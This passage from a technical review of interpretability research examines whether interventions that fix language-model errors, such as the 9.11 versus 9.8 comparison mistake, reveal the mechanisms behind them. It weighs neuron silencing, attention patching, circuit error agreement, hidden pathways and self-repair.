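The random groups can't rule out distraction unless those neurons were about as active on the questions as the Bible neurons, because silencing 500 neurons that are already nearly silent won't do much. An anecdote also fits the distraction explanation. A reader of Transluce's launch letter used Monitor after the model answered that the letter r occurs zero times in "berry". The reader found active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two.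 The rupee neurons may have supplied a misleading meaning, or they may just have been a distraction.

There is also reason to suspect that the neurons have several functions. Choi and colleagues described each neuron from the passages that activate it most, and they acknowledge that neurons with a high attribution are sometimes active at lower levels, which the description may not cover. Even accurate labels can be ambiguous. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of model features, lists an SAE feature in the base Llama 3.1 8B model that responds to Bible translations. The words this feature promotes most include "version" and "versions", so a feature like it could be involved in reading 9.11 as a software version rather than as a chapter and verse.

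*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that such a repair can mislead even when the same change to random neurons fails. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen model as it chose between two capital cities. This cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the lead. The neurons were almost equally active on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on. There was no sign that it also removed information about the particular country.

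The abstract of Steinhardt's December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presented Monitor as a tool for understanding why models make the 9.11 error. This claims more than the experiment showed, because the researchers had left open what the neurons were doing.

### Copying attention from a prompt that works

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, started from a different observation, that the model's answer depends on the layout of the prompt. The model chose 9.11 when the question came in the official chat format or with the labels "Q:" and "A:", but 9.8 when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

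Sandoval saved the model's internal values from a run in the working format and copied them into a run in the failing Q&A format. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only layer 10's attention output produced the right answer, but copying layer 9's or layer 11's did not. Copying from the failing format into the working one caused the error. Any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, but seven even-numbered heads or any number of odd-numbered ones were not.

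Sandoval concluded from this and an SAE analysis that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do other things. In the failing format, features that respond to the layout become about 1.5 times as active and override the features that compare numbers.

The 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as one success, because every trial repeated the same computation. Each used the same question at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers.

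| Pair | Q&A format | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | no error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | no error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | no error to repair |

Sandoval describes this as success on 80 per cent of the pairs, but the patch repaired one of the two that failed.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads the repair needs. Sandoval writes in the introduction that all 32 heads are necessary and that no subset achieves even partial success, but later writes that any eight even heads are sufficient. One figure shows each even head succeeding alone, but a table shows single heads failing. Sandoval also reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which would take more than 6.5 million runs. But the paper reports a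 total of just over 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time, so the full test can't have happened as described.

The proposed reason for the threshold doesn't work either. According to Sandoval, the comparison needs five features, each head activates two or three of them, and only eight heads together can activate all five. But if removing any one of the eight heads makes the repair fail, each head must supply a feature that the other seven don't, which would take at least eight features, not five. A systematic difference between odd and even heads would also be surprising, because a head's number is only a label. Swapping two neighbouring heads along with their weights would leave the model's computation unchanged.

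Other discrepancies make it unclear what the patch copied. An appendix gives the Q&A prompt as the working one, but in the main text it is the failing one. The paper also describes the patch sometimes as copying what the heads output and sometimes as copying where they attend. The difference matters because a head's output can carry information about the answer.

The patch comes from a run on the same question that was already going to end in the right answer. So even if the repair works exactly as reported, it might restore a general ability to compare decimals, or it might pass on something more specific, such as "choose the first number". *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer of the more specific kind in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. When internal values from a comparison of 60 and 10 were copied into a comparison of 3 and 10, the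 model answered 3, because the patch had carried over the position of the larger number but not its value. Qwen compares the numbers halfway through its layers, so Llama may not have compared them yet by layer 10, but Sandoval's experiment can't show whether it has.

A patch might also repair the error by accident. As a control, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applied random patches to a model on 42 yes-or-no questions it had answered wrongly. The model then got 31 per cent of them right, because scrambling its internal state made it more likely to answer "Yes". In the 9.8 and 9.11 question, the right answer is always the first number, so a patch that made the model favour the first number would get a perfect score.

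*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) sets out controls for patches of this kind. One copies values from the failing run back into itself, to check that the patching procedure has no effect of its own. Another copies values from a successful run on a different problem. If this patch works just as well, the repair doesn't depend on information about the particular problem.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

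Sandoval suggests that the error has a deeper cause in how models store numbers, citing Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). Levy and Geva noticed that when Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, got a sum wrong, it usually got only one digit wrong. When it compared numbers that differed in one digit, it made mistakes in 6 per cent of cases when that was the units digit, 3 per cent when it was the tens and 8 per cent when it was the hundreds. If the model stored numbers by size, numbers a hundred or more apart should have been the easiest to compare.

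Levy and Geva proposed that the model stores each digit $t$ separately, as a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right).$$

Probes for these points recovered every digit of a new number 91 per cent of the time, while a similar probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. To test whether the model uses the points, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts 5, and asked the model to add zero to the number. For example, moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for a random replacement. The model therefore seems to use the digits, but it may also store numbers in other ways.

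Storing digits separately would not by itself cause the 9.11 error. Comparing 9.8 with 9.11 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because 8 is larger than 1 in the first decimal place. The error follows only if the model treats "11" as a whole number with a 1 in the tens place, where "8" has nothing. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions for later work. Their edits changed numbers the model had right and did not repair an error, so the digit account has not passed the test that the other two have.

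Other studies suggest that models also store the size of a number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe of the model's internal state identified the larger number 94.8 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 55.1 per cent of the time. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B compares whole numbers along directions that represent their size, and that moving the internal state along those directions changes the answer predictably. Qwen does this even though its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the presence of separate digits in a model doesn't show that it uses them to compare numbers.

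### Rivals or parts of one story

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that contradictory explanations can pass the same test. They trained a very small network on a logical function and enumerated possible explanations of how it worked. Two different algorithms passed the causal tests perfectly, each at several places in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise warns that a high score for one explanation on such a test doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

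But explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Méloux and colleagues say two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the model. By that standard, the three accounts of the 9.11 error could all be true. Sandoval's concerns when the error occurs, Transluce's concerns why the model treats 11 as larger than 8, and Levy and Geva's concerns how it stores the two numbers. Perhaps the Q&A format changes what the attention heads in layer 10 pass on, which makes the model more likely to read the numbers as verses or dates, and the model then compares 11 with 8 as whole numbers, digit by digit.

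Some evidence suggests that context can shift how a model reads a number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers. The ratings reflected both numerical distance and the number of characters that would have to change to turn one number into the other. The character measure explained 31 per cent of the variation in the ratings when the prompt presented the numbers as text, but only 16 per cent when it presented them as integers. In a related test, the models had to pick the quantity closest to a target such as 331 from options such as 231 and 357, and their tendency to treat numbers as text led to some wrong answers.

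Some of Sandoval's results don't fit this combined explanation well. The model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in the Q&A format, although 8.12 looks as much like a verse or a date as 9.11 does. Associations with September 11 might make 9.11 special, but then it is odd that the model also fails on 10.11. Sandoval also used Monitor to list ten neurons that respond to "9.11" and found that their activity differed by at most 0.12 between the chat format and the working format. This is weak evidence against the idea that the format acts through Bible neurons, because the ten neurons were not chosen for their connection with the Bible.

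The sharper conflict is between different explanations of the same repair. The Bible neurons may lead the model to read 9.8 and 9.11 as verses, or they may only distract it. The layer-10 patch may restore the ability to compare decimals, or it may carry over the answer. The published results would be about equally likely under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule they barely change the odds between the two.

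### What each view makes of the case

Someone who thinks repairs support explanations would give Transluce's experiment much more weight than Sandoval's, because it covered far more questions and switching off random neurons did not fix the error. The experiment is good evidence that the Bible neurons contribute to the error, but not that they do so by making the model treat the numbers as chapter and verse.

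Two very different interventions fix the same error, so critics would conclude that neither has found the one place where it arises. They already had a similar result from optimized edits at random sites, but neither repair here involved any training. Yavuz found the same thing on a smaller scale. He could change the answer to a two-step reasoning question by copying the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question. Two subsets of the 12, with no neuron in common, were each enough to do this for three out of ten questions in a Qwen model, seven out of ten in a Llama model and seven out of eight in a Gemma model.

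Neither repair is worth using for someone interested only in results. With the Bible neurons off, the model still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Sandoval's patch requires a run in the working format, which already gives the right answer, so a developer could use that format instead. Ordinary fine-tuning may do better. On the mixed-notation task, Yuchi and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 55.1 to 96.4 per cent. They also tried training that rewarded the model for representing the comparison more clearly inside. This helped on average across seven models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse, at 95.8 per cent.

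### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with several hundred pairs that the model gets wrong in the Q&A format and right in the working format. The larger number should come first in half of them, so that a preference for one position can't look like a repair. The researchers should choose the neurons and the layer using one set of pairs and test those choices on another.

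| Test | Result that supports the explanation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use pairs that cannot be verses or dates | fewer errors | as many errors |
| Silence equally active neurons unrelated to verses or dates | little improvement | as much improvement as with Bible neurons |
| Give the Bible neurons their values from questions about whole numbers | as much improvement as silencing them | little improvement |
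| Copy layer-10 attention from a question where the larger number is in the other position | the model answers its own question correctly | the model picks the position that was right in the other question |
| Change only the stored tens digit of "11" to 0 | the model now picks 9.8 | the model still picks 9.11 |

The first three tests concern the Bible neurons. The one with whole numbers adapts Yavuz's control. Whole numbers don't look like verses, so if the neurons are just as active on them, they probably aren't signalling verses. Replacing the neurons' values with values from other decimal comparisons would not be a fair test, because every decimal might look like a verse.

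The test of the tens digit would show whether the model compares digits or sizes, provided the edit doesn't change the stored size of the number. The test can't distinguish the digit explanation from the verse explanation, because a model that reads the decimals as verses still has to compare 11 with 8. It also needs a more reliable edit than Levy and Geva's, which rarely produced exactly the intended number.

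To find out whether the two repairs belong to one story, researchers could combine them. They would apply the layer-10 patch while holding the Bible neurons in later steps at their values from the failing run. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, the part of the repair that depends on those neurons is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{patch, neurons held}} - A_{\text{failing}}}{A_{\text{patch}} - A_{\text{failing}}}.$$

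A value near 1 would mean that the patch works through the Bible neurons, and a value near 0 would mean that it works in some other way. Holding other, equally active neurons fixed would show how much of the loss comes from holding any neurons at all. Neuronpedia also lists a feature in layer 11 of this model that responds to chapter and verse markers. Layer 11 comes just after the patch, so researchers could check directly whether the patch makes this feature less active.

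The easiest test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to replace 9.8 and 9.11 with 412.8 and 412.11. No book of the Bible has 412 chapters and no calendar has 412 months, so if verses and dates cause the error, the model should make fewer mistakes with the new pair. Unusual numbers might be harder for other reasons, so researchers should also ask about pairs such as 412.8 and 412.3, where comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the right answer.

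## Whether the repair acts on what caused the failure

Both repairs of the 9.11 error worked, but nobody knows whether either acted on its cause. A fix can bypass the cause in several ways. The explanation behind it may cover how the model gets answers right but not why it gets some wrong. The intervention may produce the right answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. Or the parts of the model that the researcher left alone may respond to the change in a way that fixes the error.

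### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

Researchers usually look for circuits using tasks that a model does well, such as the name task. GPT-2 Small nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but it makes some mistakes. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara".

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the published circuit for this task makes the same mistakes, along with circuits from three automated search methods. They kept each circuit running and replaced the contributions outside it with averages from similar prompts. They then compared the circuit's choice between the two names, $\hat{y}_C$, with the full model's choice, $\hat{y}_M$. If $y$ is the right name, the two scores are

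$$A_{\text{correct}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{error}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

*Correct agreement* is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and *error agreement* is the same share for the model's wrong answers. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The table shows both scores as percentages. The last two columns include only right and wrong answers for which the model had a similar margin between the two names.

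| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct, similar margins | Error, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

The usual scores for a circuit are barely affected by this problem, because the model got only 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time without reproducing any of the model's errors.

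The hand-found circuit includes inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, and strengthening them could well repair the "Courtney" error. But the circuit by itself gives the right name for about 85 per cent of the prompts that the model gets wrong. In those cases, something outside the circuit must contribute to the error, and the repair would overpower it without removing it. Merullo and colleagues may have done the same when they repaired the colour task, since they gave the inhibition heads a good signal without explaining why the heads normally get a poor one.

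In the columns with similar margins, the circuits for the name task still do better on right answers than on errors, by 39 points or more. This gap can't be explained only by errors being close calls, which almost any disturbance can reverse, because the right answers in these columns were just as close. The large gap doesn't carry over to every circuit, and closeness is a stronger explanation on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There, one circuit in a Llama model reproduced 80.0 per cent of the right answers overall and 54.9 per cent of the errors, but only 46.7 per cent of the right answers with margins similar to the errors.

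The rarity of errors doesn't explain the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one of the automated searches, error agreement rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but correct agreement fell from 98.7 to 91.0.

They had more success adding parts to the hand-found circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, and kept 63. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered correct agreement only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent.

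Adding parts brings any circuit closer to the full model, so some improvement was likely whichever parts were added. Random additions of the same structure reached between 17 and 41 per cent. The larger circuit might also have gained a general preference for the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer in this task. To check this, Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the repeated name's score in the original circuit, choosing its size so that correct agreement fell by the same amount as in the larger circuit. Error agreement reached only 20.4 per cent. An earlier repair, which replaced the missing parts with averages from prompts that the model got wrong, had seemed to help, but a similar shift in the scores reproduced at least as many errors.

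Adding the heads made the circuit reproduce 137 of the model's errors. Many of the added heads supply information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone, which changes the signal that the inhibition heads send. When the researchers copied only this changed signal into the original, hand-found circuit, it made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. That circuit therefore already contained the heads through which most of these errors pass, but lacked the input that changes their signal. A repair at the inhibition heads could succeed and seem to confirm the original explanation, even though that explanation leaves out the object's effect.

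### Searching for the parts behind an error

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the failures instead. They define an error circuit as a small set of units that can be switched off to correct a model's failures while leaving its right answers intact. Each unit is one row of an MLP weight matrix. They collect questions that the model gets wrong and have another language model correct each answer with as few changes as possible. Then they train a mask that switches rows off, so that the corrected answers become more likely and the answers that were already right stay likely.

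A long calculation can go wrong early and drift away from any prepared answer, so the researchers also let the masked model write several answers of its own and adjust the mask to favour the better ones. They switch rows back on if the correction holds without masking them. To make the repair permanent, they fine-tune only the rows in the final circuit.

They tried this on failures from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 1.40 per cent of the rows raised accuracy on the failures from 6.0 to 69.0 per cent, and fine-tuning those rows raised it to 75.5. These scores cover the whole repair set, three-quarters of which was training data. On the ordinary GSM8K test, fine-tuning the circuit raised accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent in Llama and from 80 to 91 in Qwen3-8B. Standard low-rank fine-tuning gave 50 per cent in Llama and 88 in Qwen. On medical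 questions, accuracy on Llama's repair set rose from 0 to 81.0 per cent, but its score on the full medical benchmark stayed at 59.

The mathematics results are good evidence that the method can repair models, but weaker evidence that the rows cause the errors. Liu and colleagues searched for rows whose suppression fixes the failures, so the success of suppressing them can't also confirm what the rows were doing. The rows might produce the errors, or suppressing them might help the model reach the right answers in some other way.

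In a control, randomly chosen sets of the same number of rows, optimized in the same way, averaged between 0 and 13.5 per cent on four groups of similar failures, compared with 90 to 95 per cent for the chosen rows. So the choice of rows matters, but this doesn't show that the chosen rows caused the mistakes.

Rephrasing the questions is a better test of cause. If certain rows produce a faulty step of reasoning, switching them off should also help when the same problem is worded differently. In each model, Liu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of five kinds of mistake, then tested whether suppressing it helped on rephrased questions. In Qwen3-8B, suppression raised accuracy by an average of 87 points on the original wording but only 15 points on the new wording. In Llama, the gain fell from 75 points to 46. Much of the repair in Qwen therefore seems tied to the wording, while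 the Llama circuits are more likely to have captured something about the reasoning itself.

### A route the model doesn't normally use

Even if a researcher has the right explanation, the intervention may activate a different mechanism, as the three-number example in the first section showed. A two-number version also shows how to detect this.

Suppose a component holds two numbers and passes only the second to the rest of the model. The first number depends on the input, but nothing later uses it. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like this *disconnected*. The second number could change the model's answer but normally stays at zero, which makes it *dormant*. On input A the component's state is $h_A = (4, 0)$, and on input B it is $h_B = (0, 0)$. The component passes on 0 in both cases, so it can't be the reason the model answers A and B differently.

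Patching from A into B along a direction $v$ of length one gives the new state

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

For the direction that mixes the two numbers equally, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, this works out as

$$h_B' = (0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2,2).$$

The component now passes on 2. Other patches from A into B show that the model doesn't keep the difference between A and B in this component, but a researcher may think it does if passing on 2 is enough to change the model's answer.

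| What the researcher copies from A | New state for B | What the component passes on |
|---|---|---|
| the first number | (4, 0) | 0 |
| the second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| the whole state | (4, 0) | 0 |
| the equal mixture | (2, 2) | 2 |

Only the mixture works, because it moves the second number to a value that neither input produces. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture has the largest effect of this kind, so a method that searches for the most effective direction may well find it.

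They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. In the name task, they trained a direction in one MLP to carry information about which of the two names comes first. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average. The cut was only 13.5 per cent when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP state made the preference slightly stronger. They then trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching along this one cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, usually reversing it. This direction passed the test that the MLP direction had failed, because the cut was still 127.5 per cent without its disconnected part.

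They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the answer, with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no knowledge of the task, so a successful patch can't show that an MLP has any.

Makelov and colleagues expect such routes to be common. Information often passes between two parts of a model through the residual stream, bypassing MLPs that play no role in the task. An MLP between the two parts still has both properties that the example relies on. Its internal values vary with the information, because it reads from the stream, and it can write almost any vector back, including the one that the later part responds to.

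The same thing happens with facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed which fact the model recalled, for instance where a landmark is. Again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They then showed that every such patch has an equivalent among the rank-one weight edits that ROME makes. If $u$ is the MLP's internal state for the subject and $u'$ is the state after the patch, set

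$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad a = W(u' - u), \qquad b^{\top}u = 1.$$

Then $W'u = Wu'$, so the edited layer produces the same output as the patched one. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact editing works in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. The edit can activate a dormant route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions, regarding them instead as discoveries about how the network represents information. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, so the two sides' positions are fairly close.

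Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test also rejects directions that are obviously right. They use a network with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the full direction gives the correct output, 5. Wu and colleagues get only 1.8 when they patch along the second part alone, so the test would count the right direction as an illusion.

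But that figure depends on leaving the second part at its original length, which is less than one. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, and Wu and colleagues say that this would make the apparent illusion worse. In their own example it removes it:

$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{5}\,(0,2,1) = (1,\;1.6,\;1.8), \qquad 2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.$$

The example therefore doesn't show that the test, as Makelov and colleagues ran it, rejects a correct direction. In general, though, a direction that the model uses may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so finding a disconnected part isn't enough to dismiss the direction.

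Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are more convincing. In the name task, the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything. For facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a study of how the model recalls facts. But it also applies to repairs used as evidence, because a researcher who corrects one fact fits the edit to a single case too.

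### How to recognise such a route

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for a part of a model that is inactive on normal inputs but affects its behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen could switch them off to tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

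Measuring how far an edited state is from normal states is not enough to tell whether a repair acts on what caused the failure. On a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that worked through planted pathways. Those interventions tended to be closer to normal states than the others.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. If $m$ is the chosen answer's lead after the intervention, they measured

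$$\frac{m - m_{\text{restricted}}}{\text{typical lead in ordinary runs}}.$$

A large value of the measure means the answer depended on neurons doing something they don't normally do. When a planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, the measure scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at picking out the successes that used it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in only some of these cases.

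Training made hidden pathways a bigger problem. When Liu and Chen trained directions on the "he" or "she" task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes relied mainly on the planted parts. This shows that training will use a hidden pathway where one exists, but not how often ordinary models have one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of one. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did in one experiment on verb agreement, but the researchers had barred the trained direction from the part of the state that normally carries the information. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary patching, though the check would miss those in which every neuron stays within its range.

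### When the rest of the model responds

A researcher who removes a component also changes the input to everything that comes after it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the later parts make up for the loss, which they call *self-repair*. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3:

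$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports that when an attention head is removed, later parts of the model compensate for the loss. This self-repair appeared on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from word to word. Sometimes the later parts more than made up for the loss, so the right word's score rose when the researchers removed a head that had supported it. Someone repairing a model by ablation who saw only that removing the head improved the answer might conclude that the head had been causing the error, when it had been pushing the model towards the right answer.

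Part of the effect arises because a transformer rescales its internal state to a standard size before computing its output. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. Suppose a head contributed 0.5 to a score of 10, and removing it raises the scaling factor by 2 per cent. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

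Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally offset the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to two heads of this kind.

The name task also has eight known backups for the mover heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, which identified the backups only slightly better than chance (0.60). Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the mover heads were removed raised this to 0.94. A researcher who tests one head at a time may therefore miss the heads that compensate after a repair.

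Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether anything steps in at all. Instead of just removing a signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from normal (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1), in models judging whether statements were true. They measured how much each later unit supported the right answer, and found that it changed roughly along a straight line:

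$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

An invented unit with $E(\lambda) = 1 - 3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the signal's strength, responds linearly to the signal. It contributes −2 in the intact model, opposing the right answer, and +1 with the signal removed, which can look like a backup taking over. At half strength it contributes −0.5, exactly halfway between the two, whereas a true backup would stay near −2 until most of the signal had gone and then switch on.

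Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has one explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but they don't cover every case, since three of the ten heads did not fit the pattern and the researchers chose the 81 units for the words they promote.

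Later parts of a model also sometimes respond to more than what a head sends them directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a group of heads in Pythia-410M with cutting only their direct connections to selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more when the group was removed, but not when only the direct connections were cut. Whatever triggers the backup heads must therefore travel at least partly by another path.

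These responses also affect how researchers choose an explanation in the first place. To test a circuit, they usually replace the signals outside it, so the parts inside have to work with unfamiliar inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this *context distortion* and asked whether it leads researchers to prefer the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they computed a standard score $F$, which measures how closely its output probabilities match the full model's, and a behavioural score $Q$, which for most tasks is how often it gives the model's answer on new prompts. A pair with a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ counts as misranked if

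$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

The researchers tested circuits from four automated search methods on four tasks. When they replaced signals with ones from other real prompts, the standard score ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two points of behaviour. When they replaced the signals with zeros instead, the rate rose to between 38 and 44 per cent, and for one method the average loss was nearly 12 points. Many repairs also work by setting parts to zero, so this second result is more worrying than the first.

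To test whether the unfamiliar inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, on new prompts as well as on those used to choose the signals. However, they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can reverse any ranking. They also measured the behavioural score with signals outside the circuit replaced by signals from other prompts, so a circuit that is "behaviourally worse" under that replacement might not be worse in the intact model.

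### Evidence that a fix ran through the original cause

In the Sydney case, switching the head off makes the model answer "Canberra", but the new answer might come from a normally inactive route or from other parts of the model reacting to the change. A researcher could start by trying to create the error, using a wording of the question that the model answers correctly and copying in the head's output from the failing prompt. If the head causes the error, the model should now answer "Sydney", even if the copied output isn't amplified. Creating the error is harder to explain by general damage than removing it, because the model has to make one particular mistake.

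Next, the researcher could restrict the neurons in the later layers of the repaired run to the ranges found when the model answers "Canberra" unaided. If the fix removed the cause, these layers should already behave much as they do in those runs, so the restriction should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer goes back to "Sydney", the fix depended on activity that the model doesn't normally show.

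The researcher should also repeat the repair while holding the later parts outside the proposed path at their values from the failing run. If the model still answers "Canberra", the repair works without any change in those parts. If it answers "Sydney" again, some of the repair's effect came through them. The researcher should hold the rescaling step fixed too, since it can change the answer even when no head or neuron responds.

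The closest published example is Zhang and colleagues' study of the object in the name task. Their extended circuit reproduced the model's mistakes, and they suspected that information about the object caused these mistakes by changing the inhibition heads' outputs. Without changing the prompt, they gave the added heads the information those heads would have received if the object had been a snack. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they made the same change while holding the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

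So about two-thirds of the corrections needed a change in the inhibition heads, as the explanation predicted, and the other 39 worked some other way. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object causes the heads' error. It also used the extended circuit, with averages in place of the omitted heads, so context distortion could affect it too. The next step would be to make the same substitution in the full model, where any backup heads outside the circuit could respond.

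## Whether removing a capability shows where it was

A researcher can correct the Sydney error just by making the model say "Canberra". Removing knowledge is harder. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget someone's phone number. An edit may stop the model from giving the number when asked in the usual way but leave it in the weights, so the model can still give it when the question is worded differently. Such an edit may reveal little about where the number is stored.

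Researchers call this kind of removal *unlearning* and check it in two main ways. One is to test the same facts in a different format, for example with a multiple-choice question instead of a sentence to complete. The other, called *relearning*, is to retrain the model lightly on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. If the facts are independent, learning some of them provides no information about the others, so a model that has lost the facts should have to guess on the ones it wasn't retrained on. If those facts come back too, the edit had only hidden them.

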